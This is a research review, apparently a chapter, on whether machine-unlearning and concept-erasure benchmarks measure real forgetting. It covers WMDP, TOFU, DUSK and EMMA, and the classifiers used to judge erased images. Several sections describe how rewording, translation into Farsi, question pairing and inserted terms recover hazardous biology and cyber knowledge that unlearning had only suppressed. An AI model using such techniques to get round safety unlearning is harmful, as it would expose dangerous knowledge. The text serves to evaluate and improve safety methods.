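First, the score must be at chance. With 1,520 four-option questions, pure guessing yields between about 22.8% and 27.2% in 95% of cases. CUT's 29.3% is above that range. If the model guessed evenly among the options whenever it could not answer a question, 29.3% would mean that it could still answer about 6% of the questions without guessing, compared with 54% before unlearning. With only 412 chemistry questions, any score from 20.8% to 29.2% is compatible with guessing.

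The developer then assumes that a wrong letter means the model could not identify the right answer. But a model that always answers B will also score about 25% if the correct letters are evenly spread. Accuracy counts only the top choice, so a model that consistently ranks the right answer second gets no credit. Normal results on MMLU show that the model can still handle lettered questions on other subjects, but not that it can handle them on this one, where the unlearning method may have scrambled its activations. A researcher could check how often the model picks each letter, examine the probabilities of all four options, and ask easy biology questions in the same format.

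The next step, generalizing from these questions to others like them, requires that the questions fairly represent the field and that nobody tuned the method to this particular set. The results on the 122 withheld questions provide some support for this, and for the separate assumption that the milder public questions stand in for truly dangerous knowledge. But 122 questions are few, and they come from the same team.

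Generalizing from multiple-choice results to other uses of the knowledge is riskier. An attacker would ask open questions, work in several languages or request help with a long task, and the developer has to assume that the model would fail at these too. WMDP provides no evidence for this assumption, and RWKU's results show that scores on two formats can differ widely after refusal training. Campbell and Fiske's approach would require several unrelated methods to show the same loss of knowledge.

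The last assumption is that a model that still had the knowledge would have shown it. This is reasonable for an ordinary model, because its developer trained it to answer as well as it can. But unlearning penalizes a model for showing the knowledge or disrupts its processing of the topic. Failure is therefore expected whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed, and even consistent failure in every format could not fully separate the two. Researchers need a test on which the two kinds of model should behave differently, such as how quickly the knowledge returns with a little further training. The recovery that Li and colleagues saw after fine-tuning cannot by itself show whether the model regained old knowledge or learned it afresh.

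## Surveys of which concepts and prompts are tested

People who use a benchmark usually want to learn about a whole field of knowledge, or about artists' styles in general, and the benchmark helps them only if the cases it tests fairly represent the rest. Its builders choose which targets to remove, which prompts to use for each, which neighbouring knowledge to check for damage, and what form the removal request takes. A gap in any of these choices is construct underrepresentation in Messick's sense.

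### A handful of text benchmarks

Thaker and colleagues surveyed the 72 papers from 2024 in the Awesome LLM Unlearning repository, a public reading list. Of these, 82% evaluate methods with one set of questions to forget and another to retain. Almost half use one of five benchmarks: TOFU, WMDP, Who's Harry Potter, PKU-SafeRLHF (a collection of safe and harmful chatbot replies) and the Training Data Extraction Challenge (20,000 passages that are easy to extract from a language model). TOFU and WMDP alone appear in 31% of the papers. Papers that use any of the five benchmarks receive about 80% of all citations to the 72 papers.

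Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that the list may reflect its curators' preferences, and their detailed description of the top five replaces PKU-SafeRLHF with RWKU. The citation figure may also overstate the benchmarks' influence, because a paper that introduces a benchmark is cited by everyone who uses the benchmark. But even this rough count shows that much of the evidence about text unlearning comes from invented authors, multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects and one series of novels.

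The usual forget and retain questions are also largely unrelated, whereas real documents overlap. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues' *DUSK* is a benchmark in which some facts occur in both the forget documents and the retain documents. A model retrained without the forget documents would still know the shared facts, so a correct method must keep them and remove only what is unique to the forget documents. Benchmarks with unrelated sets cannot test this.

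### Requests that come without a forget set

Most benchmarks supply the material to forget. But a songwriter who complains to an AI company would probably supply only a title, and someone would have to find the relevant text among trillions of words. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) built the CleanSlate benchmark around this task in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*. It contains 50 books and 4,616 songs from the Billboard charts of 1970 to 2025.

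One study found that a song's words spread far beyond lyrics sites. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" turned up in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a sandwich review. In one training corpus, exact five-word matches covered 94.2% of the song across at least 147 documents. Lyrics can also be older than the song itself. About 20% of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" matched a corpus that predates the song, because it quotes a poem from 1910.

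CleanSlate measures whether a model can recite a work. It cuts the work into overlapping windows, gives the model 100 characters and calculates the probability that the model will continue with exactly the next 100. A window is extractable if that probability is at least 0.001. Each unlearning request names 50 works that the model can partly recite. A search procedure selects the forget set, an unlearning method modifies the model, and the benchmark counts extractable windows again, both for the requested works and for the others. The benchmark also includes 12,088 questions about the works' content, since a model that stops reciting a novel should still be able to answer questions about its plot.

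A standard keyword search followed by SimNPO reduced the number of extractable windows by 21.4% for the requested works and 23.4% for works that nobody had asked to remove, averaged over six models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reductions were 28.9% for the requested works and 51.2% for the others. Jha and colleagues then used the test passages as the forget set instead of searching for text. This removed the requested text almost completely, but it also suppressed other works and reduced some models' general abilities, so finding the right text is only part of the difficulty.

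The original text may not be the best material to train on. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), machine-written textbook chapters about Harry Potter worked better as a forget set than excerpts from the novels. When a benchmark supplies the forget set, its score therefore reflects both the method and that set. A developer who has to assemble the set may get a very different result.

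### How many concepts image papers test

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, compared the evaluations in nine papers that introduce concept-erasure methods and ten that introduce benchmarks or attacks. Most of the method papers test between 7 and 20 concepts. The two exceptions are the papers on UCE and on MACE, a method designed to erase many concepts at once. These are some of the counts, with EMMA's own for comparison:

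| Paper | Objects | Celebrities | Styles | Unsafe content | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 10 | – | 5 | 1 | – |
| UCE | 10 | – | 1,000 | 1 | – |
| MACE | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1 | – |
| UnlearnCanvas | 20 | – | 60 | – | – |
| HUB | – | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| EMMA | 79 | 50 | 40 | 7 | 30 |

(The UnlearnCanvas row follows Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*. Wei and colleagues list its two numbers the other way round.)

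A paper can test many concepts and still leave most of the subject untested. UCE's thousand styles, for example, provide no evidence about celebrities and little about unsafe content. Only three of the nine method papers and three of the ten other papers use prompts that describe the target without naming it. None of the method papers, and only three of the others, check what happens to concepts that resemble the target.

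### Names and descriptions

Wei and colleagues tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts. They prompted each edited generator with the concept's name and with short and long descriptions written by ChatGPT. One description for "dog" was of a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail. To check the descriptions, four English speakers read a sample and chose the concept each one described from five options. They were correct 91% of the time for short descriptions and 93% for long ones.

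EMMA reports the share of images in which a classifier does not find the target. Turned round, so that lower is better, the results for the 79 objects are:

| Generator | Target appears when named | Target appears when described at length |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 94.3% | 76.8% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% |

Judged by names alone, MACE has nearly solved the problem and UCE is the weakest of the three. With long descriptions UCE does best. The unedited row matters as well, because even an intact generator often fails to draw an object from a description. Relative to that baseline, MACE lets through 1.5% of the target images when the prompt names the object and 38% when it describes it. (Wei and colleagues' classifier is less accurate on images from edited generators, which is a separate problem.)

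The same test has almost no value for celebrities. The unedited generator draws the right person from a long description in only 7.5% of images, so it would score 92.5 out of 100 for erasure even though nothing has been erased. MACE scores 97.6, which is hardly better. Artistic styles have a similar problem, since the unedited generator scores 89.1. A harder prompt improves coverage only if the original model can produce the concept from it, and benchmarks should report the unedited model's score so that readers can check this.

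### Damage to neighbouring concepts

How well a generator appears to keep other concepts after erasure depends on which concepts are tested. In EMMA, Stable Diffusion originally drew random objects and objects similar to the target equally well, at about 94%. After MACE erased an object, the figure was 91.6% for random objects but 79.4% for similar ones. A generator may draw motorbikes less well after "bicycle" is erased, and a test on random objects will seldom show this.

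Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) designed EraseBench, the benchmark in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, around relations between concepts. It has more than 100 concepts in four groups: objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles, members of the same category (goldfish and guppy), and things people mention in pairs (sun and moon). They tested five methods with at least ten prompts per concept and ten images per prompt, and used CLIP to decide what each image showed.

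Receler, a method trained against adversarial prompts, removed targets thoroughly. In the category group, CLIP's recognition of the erased concept fell from 83.3% of images to 4.2%, but its recognition of neighbouring concepts also fell, from 92.1% to 36.7%. UCE did the least damage to neighbours but removed targets less thoroughly. For lookalike objects, CLIP still recognized the erased concept in 41.8% of UCE's images, and in 68.3% when the prompt used a synonym. Eleven people who compared images of neighbours from before and after erasure also preferred the earlier ones for overall quality.

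These results suggest that a benchmark should test the concepts closest to the target. Benitez Pereira and colleagues tested whether closeness predicts damage. They assembled 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes, erased each one separately with three methods, and then generated pictures of everything else in its group. The experiment used 900 edited generators and 360,000 images. None of their four similarity measures predicted damage well across all groups and methods. The best result came from the SPARE method on scenes, where the concept most similar to the target was among the five most damaged in 56 of 100 cases, compared with about 5 by chance. For MUNBa, another method, the result was barely above chance.

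The two findings are compatible. EMMA compares lookalikes with random objects, whereas I-CARE only compares things of the same kind, such as two dog breeds, so similarity varies less and can have less effect. I-CARE's measurements are also noisy. Its images of people and scenes were mistakenly generated with different random seeds before and after erasure, which makes any real relation harder to detect. Still, when SPARE erased an indoor ice rink, images of a boxing ring degraded more than images of a waterfall, even though the similarity measure placed the waterfall closer to the rink. A benchmark that checks five hand-picked neighbours can miss such cases.

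A test can also miss damage if the neighbouring concepts it covers are the ones the developer protected. Benitez Pereira and colleagues erased "football field" with different retain sets. The CLIP score of indoor basketball courts fell by 15.5 points when the retain set contained no sports venues, but by 0.1 when it contained only sports venues. A fair test therefore needs some neighbours that were not in the retain set. However, Amara and colleagues found that the erased concept gradually came back as they added similar concepts to the retain set.

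### Objects that are too easy

Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, object to the concepts that papers usually choose. Many papers use Imagenette, a set of ten classes that its creator picked from a larger image collection because they are easy to classify. Fuchi and Takagi's evaluation, EraseEval, applies 11 methods to 18 concepts, including three from Imagenette (tench, gas pump and golf ball) and three from CIFAR-10 (cat, dog and frog), a collection of everyday objects.

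Their first metric is zero if the target still appears. Otherwise it measures how closely a caption of the new image matches a caption of the original, so a model prompted for an erased celebrity scores highest when it draws a different person. All 11 methods score between 0.94 and 0.97 when averaged over the three Imagenette objects, but on cat, dog and frog they range from 0.00 for ESD to 0.96 for Receler.

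Besides hiding the differences between methods, testing on the easy objects ranks them in nearly the opposite order from testing on the hard ones. The rank correlation between the methods' average scores on the two sets of three objects is −0.84. This is probably because, when every method removes the target, the methods that change the picture least score highest, and those methods tend to fail on cats and dogs. Six objects are too few to establish a general rule, but they do show that success on Imagenette is not evidence of success on harder objects.

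Difficulty also varies within a category. For Van Gogh's style, all 11 methods score at least 0.93 on the first metric, but nine score below 0.02 on a second metric, which uses prompts that suggest the target without naming it, such as a swirling starry night. For Greg Rutkowski, a contemporary fantasy illustrator, every method scores above 0.5 on the second metric, so a benchmark that tested only his style would make erasure look fairly robust to rewording.

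### Ten objects, worked through

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) report results in *M-ErasureBench* that let us calculate how much the choice of concepts can change a comparison between two methods. They erased each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated 150 images per class from plain prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by the class name. The reproduction rate is the percentage of images in which a detector finds the erased object.

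| Class | ESD | UCE | ESD minus UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 27.33 | 36.00 | −8.67 |
| Automobile | 59.33 | 44.00 | 15.33 |
| Bird | 10.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Cat | 31.33 | 9.33 | 22.00 |
| Deer | 16.67 | 7.33 | 9.34 |
| Dog | 22.67 | 6.00 | 16.67 |
| Frog | 19.33 | 14.67 | 4.66 |
| Horse | 18.67 | 5.33 | 13.34 |
| Ship | 32.00 | 30.67 | 1.33 |
| Truck | 27.33 | 28.00 | −0.67 |
| **Average** | **26.47** | **18.47** | **8.00** |

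UCE looks better by 8 points. To see how firm that is, treat the ten classes as a random sample of objects. The differences in the last column have a standard deviation of 9.22, so the standard error of their average is 9.22 ÷ √10 = 2.92. With ten classes the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.262, which gives

8.00 ± 2.262 × 2.92 = 1.4 to 14.6

UCE's lead is therefore probably real for objects like these, but it could be very small or nearly twice as large as measured. Receler's average is 15.00, a 3.5-point lead over UCE, but the interval for that lead runs from −4.5 to 11.4, so the same calculation does not establish that Receler is better.

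Testing fewer classes could reverse the ranking. ESD scores 27.33 on both airplane and truck, while UCE scores 36.00 and 28.00, an average of 32.00, so ESD would win on those two classes alone. Of the 45 possible pairs of classes, four reverse the order, and all four include airplane.

More images per class would not narrow the interval much. With 150 images, chance alone would make the difference within a class vary by about 4.5 points. That accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the last column, and the rest comes from variation between classes. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 85 classes, slightly more than the number of objects in EMMA.

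The ten classes are not a random sample either, since six are animals and four are vehicles. UCE leads by 12.1 points on the animals but only 1.8 on the vehicles, so the overall average is a poor guide to results on other kinds of object, such as kitchen appliances.

Other benchmarks also rank ESD and UCE differently on the same base model. When EMMA's prompts name the object, ESD does better, with the target appearing in 10.3% of images against 17.4% for UCE. ESD also does better on EraseBench's lookalike objects, with 24.5% against 41.8%, but UCE does better on objects under EraseEval's first metric, with 0.835 against 0.485. These evaluations differ in their prompts, judges and method settings as well as their objects, so the choice of concepts may be only part of the explanation. The interval above does not account for the other differences.

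### When a narrow set is enough

The first advantage of small, fixed sets is that they take less computing time. Fuchi and Takagi left AdvUnlearn out of their study because it needed more than five hours to erase one concept. At that rate, erasing EMMA's 206 concepts would take over six weeks. Benitez Pereira and colleagues discovered their mistake with the random seeds but had the resources to correct it only for the dog breeds.

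A shared set also makes comparisons more precise. Because ESD and UCE were tested on the same ten classes, the effect of a class that is hard for both, such as automobile, mostly cancels out of the difference. If two papers had tested them on separate sets of ten classes with the same averages and spread, the interval for the 8-point difference would have run from about −5 to 21, which is too wide to show which method was better.

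For text, an artificial test set may be the only way to know where a model's knowledge came from. *LUME*, a benchmark with short machine-written novels, avoids real books because their content also appears in documents the model is supposed to keep. A model may have learned facts about Harry Potter from Wikipedia, for instance. TOFU's invented authors have the same advantage. These sets represent real unlearning requests poorly, but they allow a clean comparison with a retain model.

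A narrow test set is adequate when the claim it supports is equally narrow. A company that must stop its generator from drawing one logo needs many prompts for that logo, including descriptions of it, and a broad selection of neighbouring concepts, but it doesn't need to test erasure of 30 other logos. A small set is also adequate for finding faults, since failure to erase "dog" is a fault however well the method handles other concepts. It can also rank methods on the concepts it contains, if those concepts are hard enough to separate the methods and the developers did not tune their methods on the test prompts.

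The defence fails when a paper tests ten objects and claims a general ability to erase concepts, or when a developer uses the average to choose a method for an untested concept. Under Weng and colleagues' plainest prompts, ESD's reproduction rate was 10% for birds and 59% for automobiles.

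## Experiments that alter the test questions

Researchers can check whether the gaps in a benchmark matter by changing its questions and running the test again. If a model has lost only one fact, harmless changes such as rewording a question or pairing it with another should barely affect its score. If the score changes a lot, it depended on something besides the lost fact.

Ordinary models also answer differently when a question changes, so experimenters should also test the original model, and the retain model if there is one, on the altered questions. If a change worsens only the unlearned model's performance, that is evidence about unlearning.

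Thaker and colleagues change the test questions only in ways an ordinary user might. They keep the questions in coherent English and on the benchmark's topic, and they do not use automated search to find weak points. A method that fails on these questions therefore fails without a deliberate attack.

Some of the failures show construct underrepresentation, and others show construct-irrelevant variance. A method may also overfit to the test by relying on features of the test questions that real questions do not share.

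### Two questions in one prompt

Each TOFU question is about one invented author. Thaker and colleagues joined the questions in pairs, one about an author the model should forget and one about an author it should remember. In their example, the first question describes Nikolai Abilov and the second describes Adwoa Ampomah. A retain model invents an answer to the first and names Ampomah correctly.

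A model trained to prefer refusals (by direct preference optimization, or DPO) replied only that it was not sure it could help, so it withheld Ampomah's name too. ECO is a filter that uses a classifier to detect prompts about the forget set and scrambles the numerical form in which the model receives them. It made the opposite mistake, letting the whole prompt through, and the model named both authors.

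Thaker and colleagues asked the retain questions alone and in pairs, then compared the replies with the correct answers. Refusal training and ECO scored well on single questions but much worse on pairs, mostly because they refused the whole prompt. Gradient ascent's score hardly changed, but it was already lower than theirs on single questions.

That stability does not mean that gradient ascent can tell the two authors apart. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, tested ten methods on similar pairs and calculated

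separability = max(R − F, 0)

where R is the average score on the retain question in a pair and F is the average score on the forget question. A perfect model would score 1. With 20 authors to forget, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set scored 0.007, and the best of the ten methods scored 0.149. Another method, which trains the model towards random guessing on the target, scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.70 for utility on single questions, but only 0.04 for separability.

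Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), a group that overlaps with Thaker's, extended the pairs to four benchmarks in a collection called BLUR. They measured how much of the original model's answer to each retain question survived unlearning, using ROUGE-L recall:

| Benchmark | Gradient ascent, asked alone | Gradient ascent, in a pair | NPO, asked alone | NPO, in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
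| Who's Harry Potter | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| WMDP | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| RWKU | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Gradient ascent is stable on TOFU but loses more than half its score on the other benchmarks. The size of these drops is uncertain because Hu and colleagues do not report how closely the original model's answers to questions asked in pairs match its answers to the same questions asked alone. In their example, even the original model states Euler's theorem differently when the question comes second.

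The paired questions reveal construct underrepresentation, since a benchmark of single-subject questions cannot test whether a model separates two subjects. Jeung and colleagues also found overfitting. When they gave refusal-trained models two retain questions together, neither about a forgotten author, the models answered the second one worse than they answered a forget question asked alone. The models had apparently learned a habit suited to single-question prompts. Training on mixed pairs raised separability on the smallest forget set to 0.55, compared with 0.28 for the best of the ten earlier methods.

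### A virus among the wrong answers

For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues took the MMLU questions that a model should still answer after unlearning and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the material to forget. An algebra question with the options 0, 4, 2 and 6 might have the virus in place of 2. They removed questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", for which the virus might be a correct answer. The change should make a question slightly easier, because someone who rules out the virus and guesses among the other options will be right 33% of the time instead of 25%.

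The original model, Zephyr-7B, generally improved, but RMU's accuracy fell by 28 points overall, to near chance, and by almost 30 points in college biology. A version of RMU with extra adversarial training did worse than chance in every subject tested.

None of the retain questions mentions the forgotten topic in passing, so they underrepresent the construct. The result also makes it more likely that construct-irrelevant variance partly explains RMU's low score on WMDP's biology questions, which are full of similar terms.

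Not every method has this weakness. When Hu and colleagues inserted terms from a longer list, RMU's score fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the scores of gradient ascent, two versions of NPO and the older method SCRUB changed by −0.6 to +1.9 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods make the forgotten terms improbable as outputs, so the model rejects the inserted option more easily. RMU's smaller loss in this experiment may mean "SARS-CoV-2" is an unusually strong trigger.

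*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) addresses the gap in coverage with WMDP++, which adds harmless questions close in meaning to the forgotten content.

### Passing the test without unlearning

Every question-answer pair in TOFU is supposed to contain the author's full name. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches the question and the model's reply for the names to forget and replaces the reply with an apology if it finds one. The filter blocked every forget question for the 2-author and 10-author sets. For the 20-author set, it blocked 99.7%, missing only one of the 400 pairs, which contained just a surname. The model's answers about all other authors stayed correct.

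The filter removes no information about the authors from the underlying model. It would not score well on TOFU's own forget quality metric, because a retain model gives made-up answers where the filter returns an apology, and the truth ratio is undefined when every text containing the name has zero probability. But the filter would get an almost perfect score in a paper that only counts refusals or wrong answers on TOFU's questions. The uniform structure of the questions makes this kind of overfitting easy.

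The filter was a deliberate demonstration, but something similar happened by accident with ECO. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) reports that ECO brought WMDP accuracy close to 25% for every model tested, including 68 language models of up to 236 billion parameters and 22 specialized ones. Thaker and colleagues examined the classifier from the first version of that paper. Its developers had trained it on the test questions and had not used the articles that WMDP supplies for unlearning.

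The testing software adds a line naming the topic before each question. For the MMLU questions, the topic was often a college subject, such as "college biology", while WMDP's topics did not contain the word "college". The classifier used this difference to separate the two sets perfectly. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier labeled only 37% of the questions correctly, which is worse than chance. Consistent results across 90 models are therefore weak evidence of unlearning, because a classifier that detects test questions can produce them with any underlying model.

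A separate set of test questions in the same format would have been a weak safeguard against this. Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier on WMDP's articles, and it did no better than chance on the multiple-choice questions. They then trained it on half of the test questions. On the other half, it cut biology accuracy to 31.7%, close to RMU's 31.2%; the base model scored 63.7% on the full set. Thaker and colleagues recommend withholding whole question formats from developers.

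### Rewording and translation

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and the gradient-ascent method LLMU on two language models. They rewrote multiple-choice questions as poems or conversations, replaced technical terms with common words, added filler text and translated the questions into 11 languages. They also put five solved questions from an unrelated subject before the real one. They tried about 40 variants in all and reported the most effective one for each model.

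The largest increase was 1,750%, for a Llama model treated with LLMU that scored 1.0% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions in the original wording and 17.8% after translation into Farsi. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because the model often gave no answer. Under the usual scoring rule, described in *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), the option with the highest probability counts as the answer, so a model cannot score near zero by failing to answer.

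Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on only those questions that a model answered, and dividing one figure by the other gives the share it answered. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on WMDP:

| Method and subject | Wording | Correct, all questions | Share answered | Correct, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, biology | Original | 3.0% | 5% | 59.4% |
| LLMU, biology | Best variant | 37.4% | 77% | 48.6% |
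| LLMU, cybersecurity | Original | 1.0% | 2% | 51.4% |
| LLMU, cybersecurity | Best variant | 17.8% | 38% | 46.8% |
| RMU, biology | Original | 10.8% | 36% | 29.6% |
| RMU, biology | Best variant | 21.3% | 70% | 30.4% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | Original | 6.0% | 18% | 33.6% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | Best variant | 16.4% | 60% | 27.4% |

The rewording mainly made the models answer more often. LLMU's answers were right about half the time, so the model still had much of the knowledge and had scored low because it was silent. If the construct is "the knowledge is gone", that silence is irrelevant variance. RMU's answers were right only about 30% of the time in either wording, which is not far above chance. Rewording made the model more talkative without showing that it knew much. (The questions a model chooses to answer may also be easier than the rest.)

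Two features of the experiment exaggerate the effect. First, for most of their models, Doshi and Stickland picked a version with accuracy below 20%, which favours models that have stopped answering. Second, the best of 40 scores is partly due to luck. A model that guessed at random on 1,520 questions 40 times would have a best score between 27% and 28%, so small gains over chance mean little.

### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

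Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, changed the format more thoroughly. They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B, using WMDP's biology material, and had the models write answers in their own words as well as choose a letter. They then used a language model trained to recognize logical implication to check whether each written answer implied the correct one. The original model's written answers did so 70% of the time.

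| Type of method | Written answers that imply the correct one |
|---|---|
| Lowers the probability of the target text | GradDiff 3%, NPO 2%, SimNPO 0%, NPO+SAM 0%, NPO+IRM 0% |
| Disturbs internal activations | RMU 16%, RR 18%, RMU+LAT 21%, TAR 0% |
| Trains refusals or similar replies | ELM 38%, DPO 24%, IDK+AP 7% |

A larger checking model and GPT-4o-mini gave much the same pattern, so it does not depend on one judge.

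The NPO and RMU models score almost the same on multiple choice (28% and 27%) but differ on written answers (2% and 16%). The multiple-choice score suffers from underrepresentation because it does not capture a difference that a user would notice. However, NPO's lower written score does not show that it removed more knowledge. On one question about virus genomes, both models chose the same wrong letter, but when asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated the string "@nate" and the RMU model wrote a meaningless phrase. Gibberish cannot imply the correct answer, whatever the model knows, so written scores also contain irrelevant variance.

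The question format matters at least as much when testing the knowledge a model should keep. Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, where NPO scored 72% on MMLU and RMU scored 76%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written solutions, RMU scored 90% and NPO scored zero. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* warns that low WMDP accuracy alone is insufficient evidence of selective forgetting, so it also reports MMLU accuracy. But in Fan and colleagues' experiment, MMLU would have missed almost all of the damage NPO did to the model's written mathematics.

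Fan and colleagues found further differences when they trained the unlearned models on new data, but for ordinary users the change of format alone alters the comparison. Changing the format can also expose knowledge directly. Thaker and colleagues cite Lynch and colleagues' finding that the model from *Who's Harry Potter?*, which its developers tested on sentence completions, accurately answers multiple-choice questions about the novels.

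### Facts that both sets share

DUSK, a benchmark by Jeung and colleagues, changes the relation between the forget set and the retain set by using documents that overlap in content. Its five documents describe 120 invented professors in different styles, such as an interview and a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document has another 12 that appear in no other. A model that unlearns one document should forget the 12 professors found only there and keep the 60 that all the documents share.

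Jeung and colleagues tested nine versions of gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and task-vector methods. The first three rows are ROUGE-L scores, and the last is an average over six general tests:

| Knowledge tested | Before unlearning | Retain model | Range across nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the forgotten document | 83.8 | 5.2 | 24.3 to 55.1 |
| Shared by all documents | 98.6 | 98.3 | 33.5 to 74.0 |
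| Only in the remaining documents | 88.7 | 84.8 | 50.7 to 69.6 |
| General ability | 40.3 | 40.6 | 35.8 to 40.3 |

Jeung and colleagues ran each method until its score in the third row fell below 70, so some of the damage comes from the design, and the comparison between rows is more informative. In eight of the nine versions, shared facts suffered a larger proportional loss than facts found only in the remaining documents, even though four of the remaining documents repeat the shared facts. At the stopping point, every method still left far more information about the 12 professors in the model than the retain model contained. General ability barely changed in most cases, so a benchmark that underrepresented the construct by using unrelated retain questions would have made the methods look much more selective.

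### Are all language-model tests this brittle?

Any language model may change its answer when someone reorders the options or rephrases the question, so the experiments might show only that language models answer inconsistently. Thaker and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that a changed answer matters more when it reveals private information, and that unlearning can make a model more vulnerable than it was before. The first point does not answer the objection because it concerns the consequences of a failure. The second can answer it, but only in experiments that include a control.

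The virus experiment has the best control. The same altered questions raised the original model's score and lowered RMU's by 28 points, so general brittleness cannot explain the drop. DUSK's retain model is also a strong control, because it shows that a model can lose the 12 professors and keep the 60.

The evidence from paired questions is more mixed. Thaker and colleagues show a retain model answering one pair correctly but do not report its score on all the pairs. Jeung and colleagues, in *SEPS*, provide a better comparison because they also pair retain questions with each other. Models answered a retain question worse beside a forget question than beside another retain question, so the question about the forgotten author has an effect beyond lengthening the prompt. In BLUR, Hu and colleagues' only control is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Pairing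 the questions hardly changed the original model's perplexity on Harry Potter (1.53 to 1.54) but raised it from 1.38 to 2.12 on WMDP, so pairing affects even the original model on some benchmarks.

The objection does not touch the name filter or ECO's classifier, because those cases show what a test will accept as unlearning.

The brittleness objection applies most directly to Doshi and Stickland, who did not run the original models on the reworded questions. Without that control, their results can't show what share of the original knowledge the rewording brought back. But brittleness explains lost answers better than it explains correct ones. A model that knew nothing about biology would be right about a quarter of the time by guessing, in any language. Llama with LLMU answered 77% of the reworded biology questions and got nearly half of those right.

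## Checks on the classifiers that judge erased images

Unlike multiple-choice questions, images have no answer key, so someone has to decide whether each one shows the target. Image benchmarks produce too many images for people to check routinely, so researchers use automatic judges, whose mistakes become part of every erasure score. If a judge makes more mistakes on one method's images than on another's, the score contains construct-irrelevant variance and can rank the methods in the wrong order.

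### The judges in use

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, list the classifiers that researchers usually rely on. With a few that appear in newer papers, the main ones are these:

| Target | Judge | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | NudeNet | Finds body parts and gives each detection a label and a confidence from 0 to 1 |
| Nudity | Open-NSFW2 | Gives the whole image one score |
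| Harmful content in general | Q16 | Uses CLIP to compare the image with learned descriptions of inappropriate content |
| Artistic style | A classifier fine-tuned on the WikiArt collection of paintings | Picks one of 129 styles |
| Celebrities | GIPHY Celebrity Detector (GCD) | Matches faces to a list of 2,300 people |
| Objects | ResNet-50 or YOLO | Recognizes everyday objects |
| Anything that words can describe | CLIP | Measures how close the image is to a text |
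| Anything that words can describe | A vision-language model | Answers written questions about the image |

Liu and colleagues argue that a benchmark built on existing detectors can't be more reliable than those detectors. They therefore assembled a dataset of real and generated images and trained a new detector on it.

An inaccurate classifier can also distort two scores at once. Wei and colleagues' EMMA benchmark uses one classifier to score both how well a method erases its target and how well it retains other concepts. If that classifier misses objects that are in the images, the method looks better at erasing and worse at retaining than it is.

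### Why erased images are hard to judge

An edited generator often produces features that are rare in a classifier's training data, such as blurred patches, skin-like textures or a face that only partly resembles a celebrity. A classifier may be unreliable on such images even if it is accurate on ordinary ones.

In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a generator on pairs of pictures, one with the target and one edited to remove it, so that it learns to leave the target out. When they examined the images that NudeNet still flagged for nudity, they found censor-like blur, men's torsos, clothed people, abstract textures, suits of armour and puppets.

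A further problem is that classifiers with a fixed list of labels must choose the nearest one even when none fits. Xiang and colleagues erased "tench", a freshwater fish, and scored the results with a standard object classifier. It labelled fishing scenes, blurred objects and other fish as tench so often that they decided not to report a number. They had a similar problem with faces after erasing Taylor Swift, when GCD matched eight images from three attacks to her. They inspected the images and thought none of the eight looked like her, but they kept the uncorrected rates in their results.

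A classifier can also miss a target because the image quality is poor. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) added random noise to generated images before passing them to NudeNet. NudeNet's average confidence fell from 0.77 on clean images to 0.68, 0.51 and 0.25 as the noise increased. Some erasure methods also degrade images, which could lower the classifier's scores in the same way.

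### Comparisons with people and with a stricter rule

Komaei Koma and colleagues also provide the largest comparison with human judgement. Five students marked whether nudity was present in 2,000 images from each of ten generators. Two classifiers scored 4,000 images from each generator. ACE and EAP in the table are fine-tuning methods, like ESD and Receler. The last column is NudeNet's rate divided by the human rate.

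| Generator | NudeNet | Open-NSFW2 | People | NudeNet ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 67.5% | 85.2% | 90.0% | 75% |
| ESD | 5.3% | 12.8% | 24.0% | 22% |
| ACE | 5.7% | 12.3% | 24.6% | 23% |
| Receler | 6.3% | 17.3% | 33.0% | 19% |
| EAP | 9.9% | 28.6% | 37.0% | 27% |
| UCE | 17.2% | 33.5% | 49.7% | 35% |

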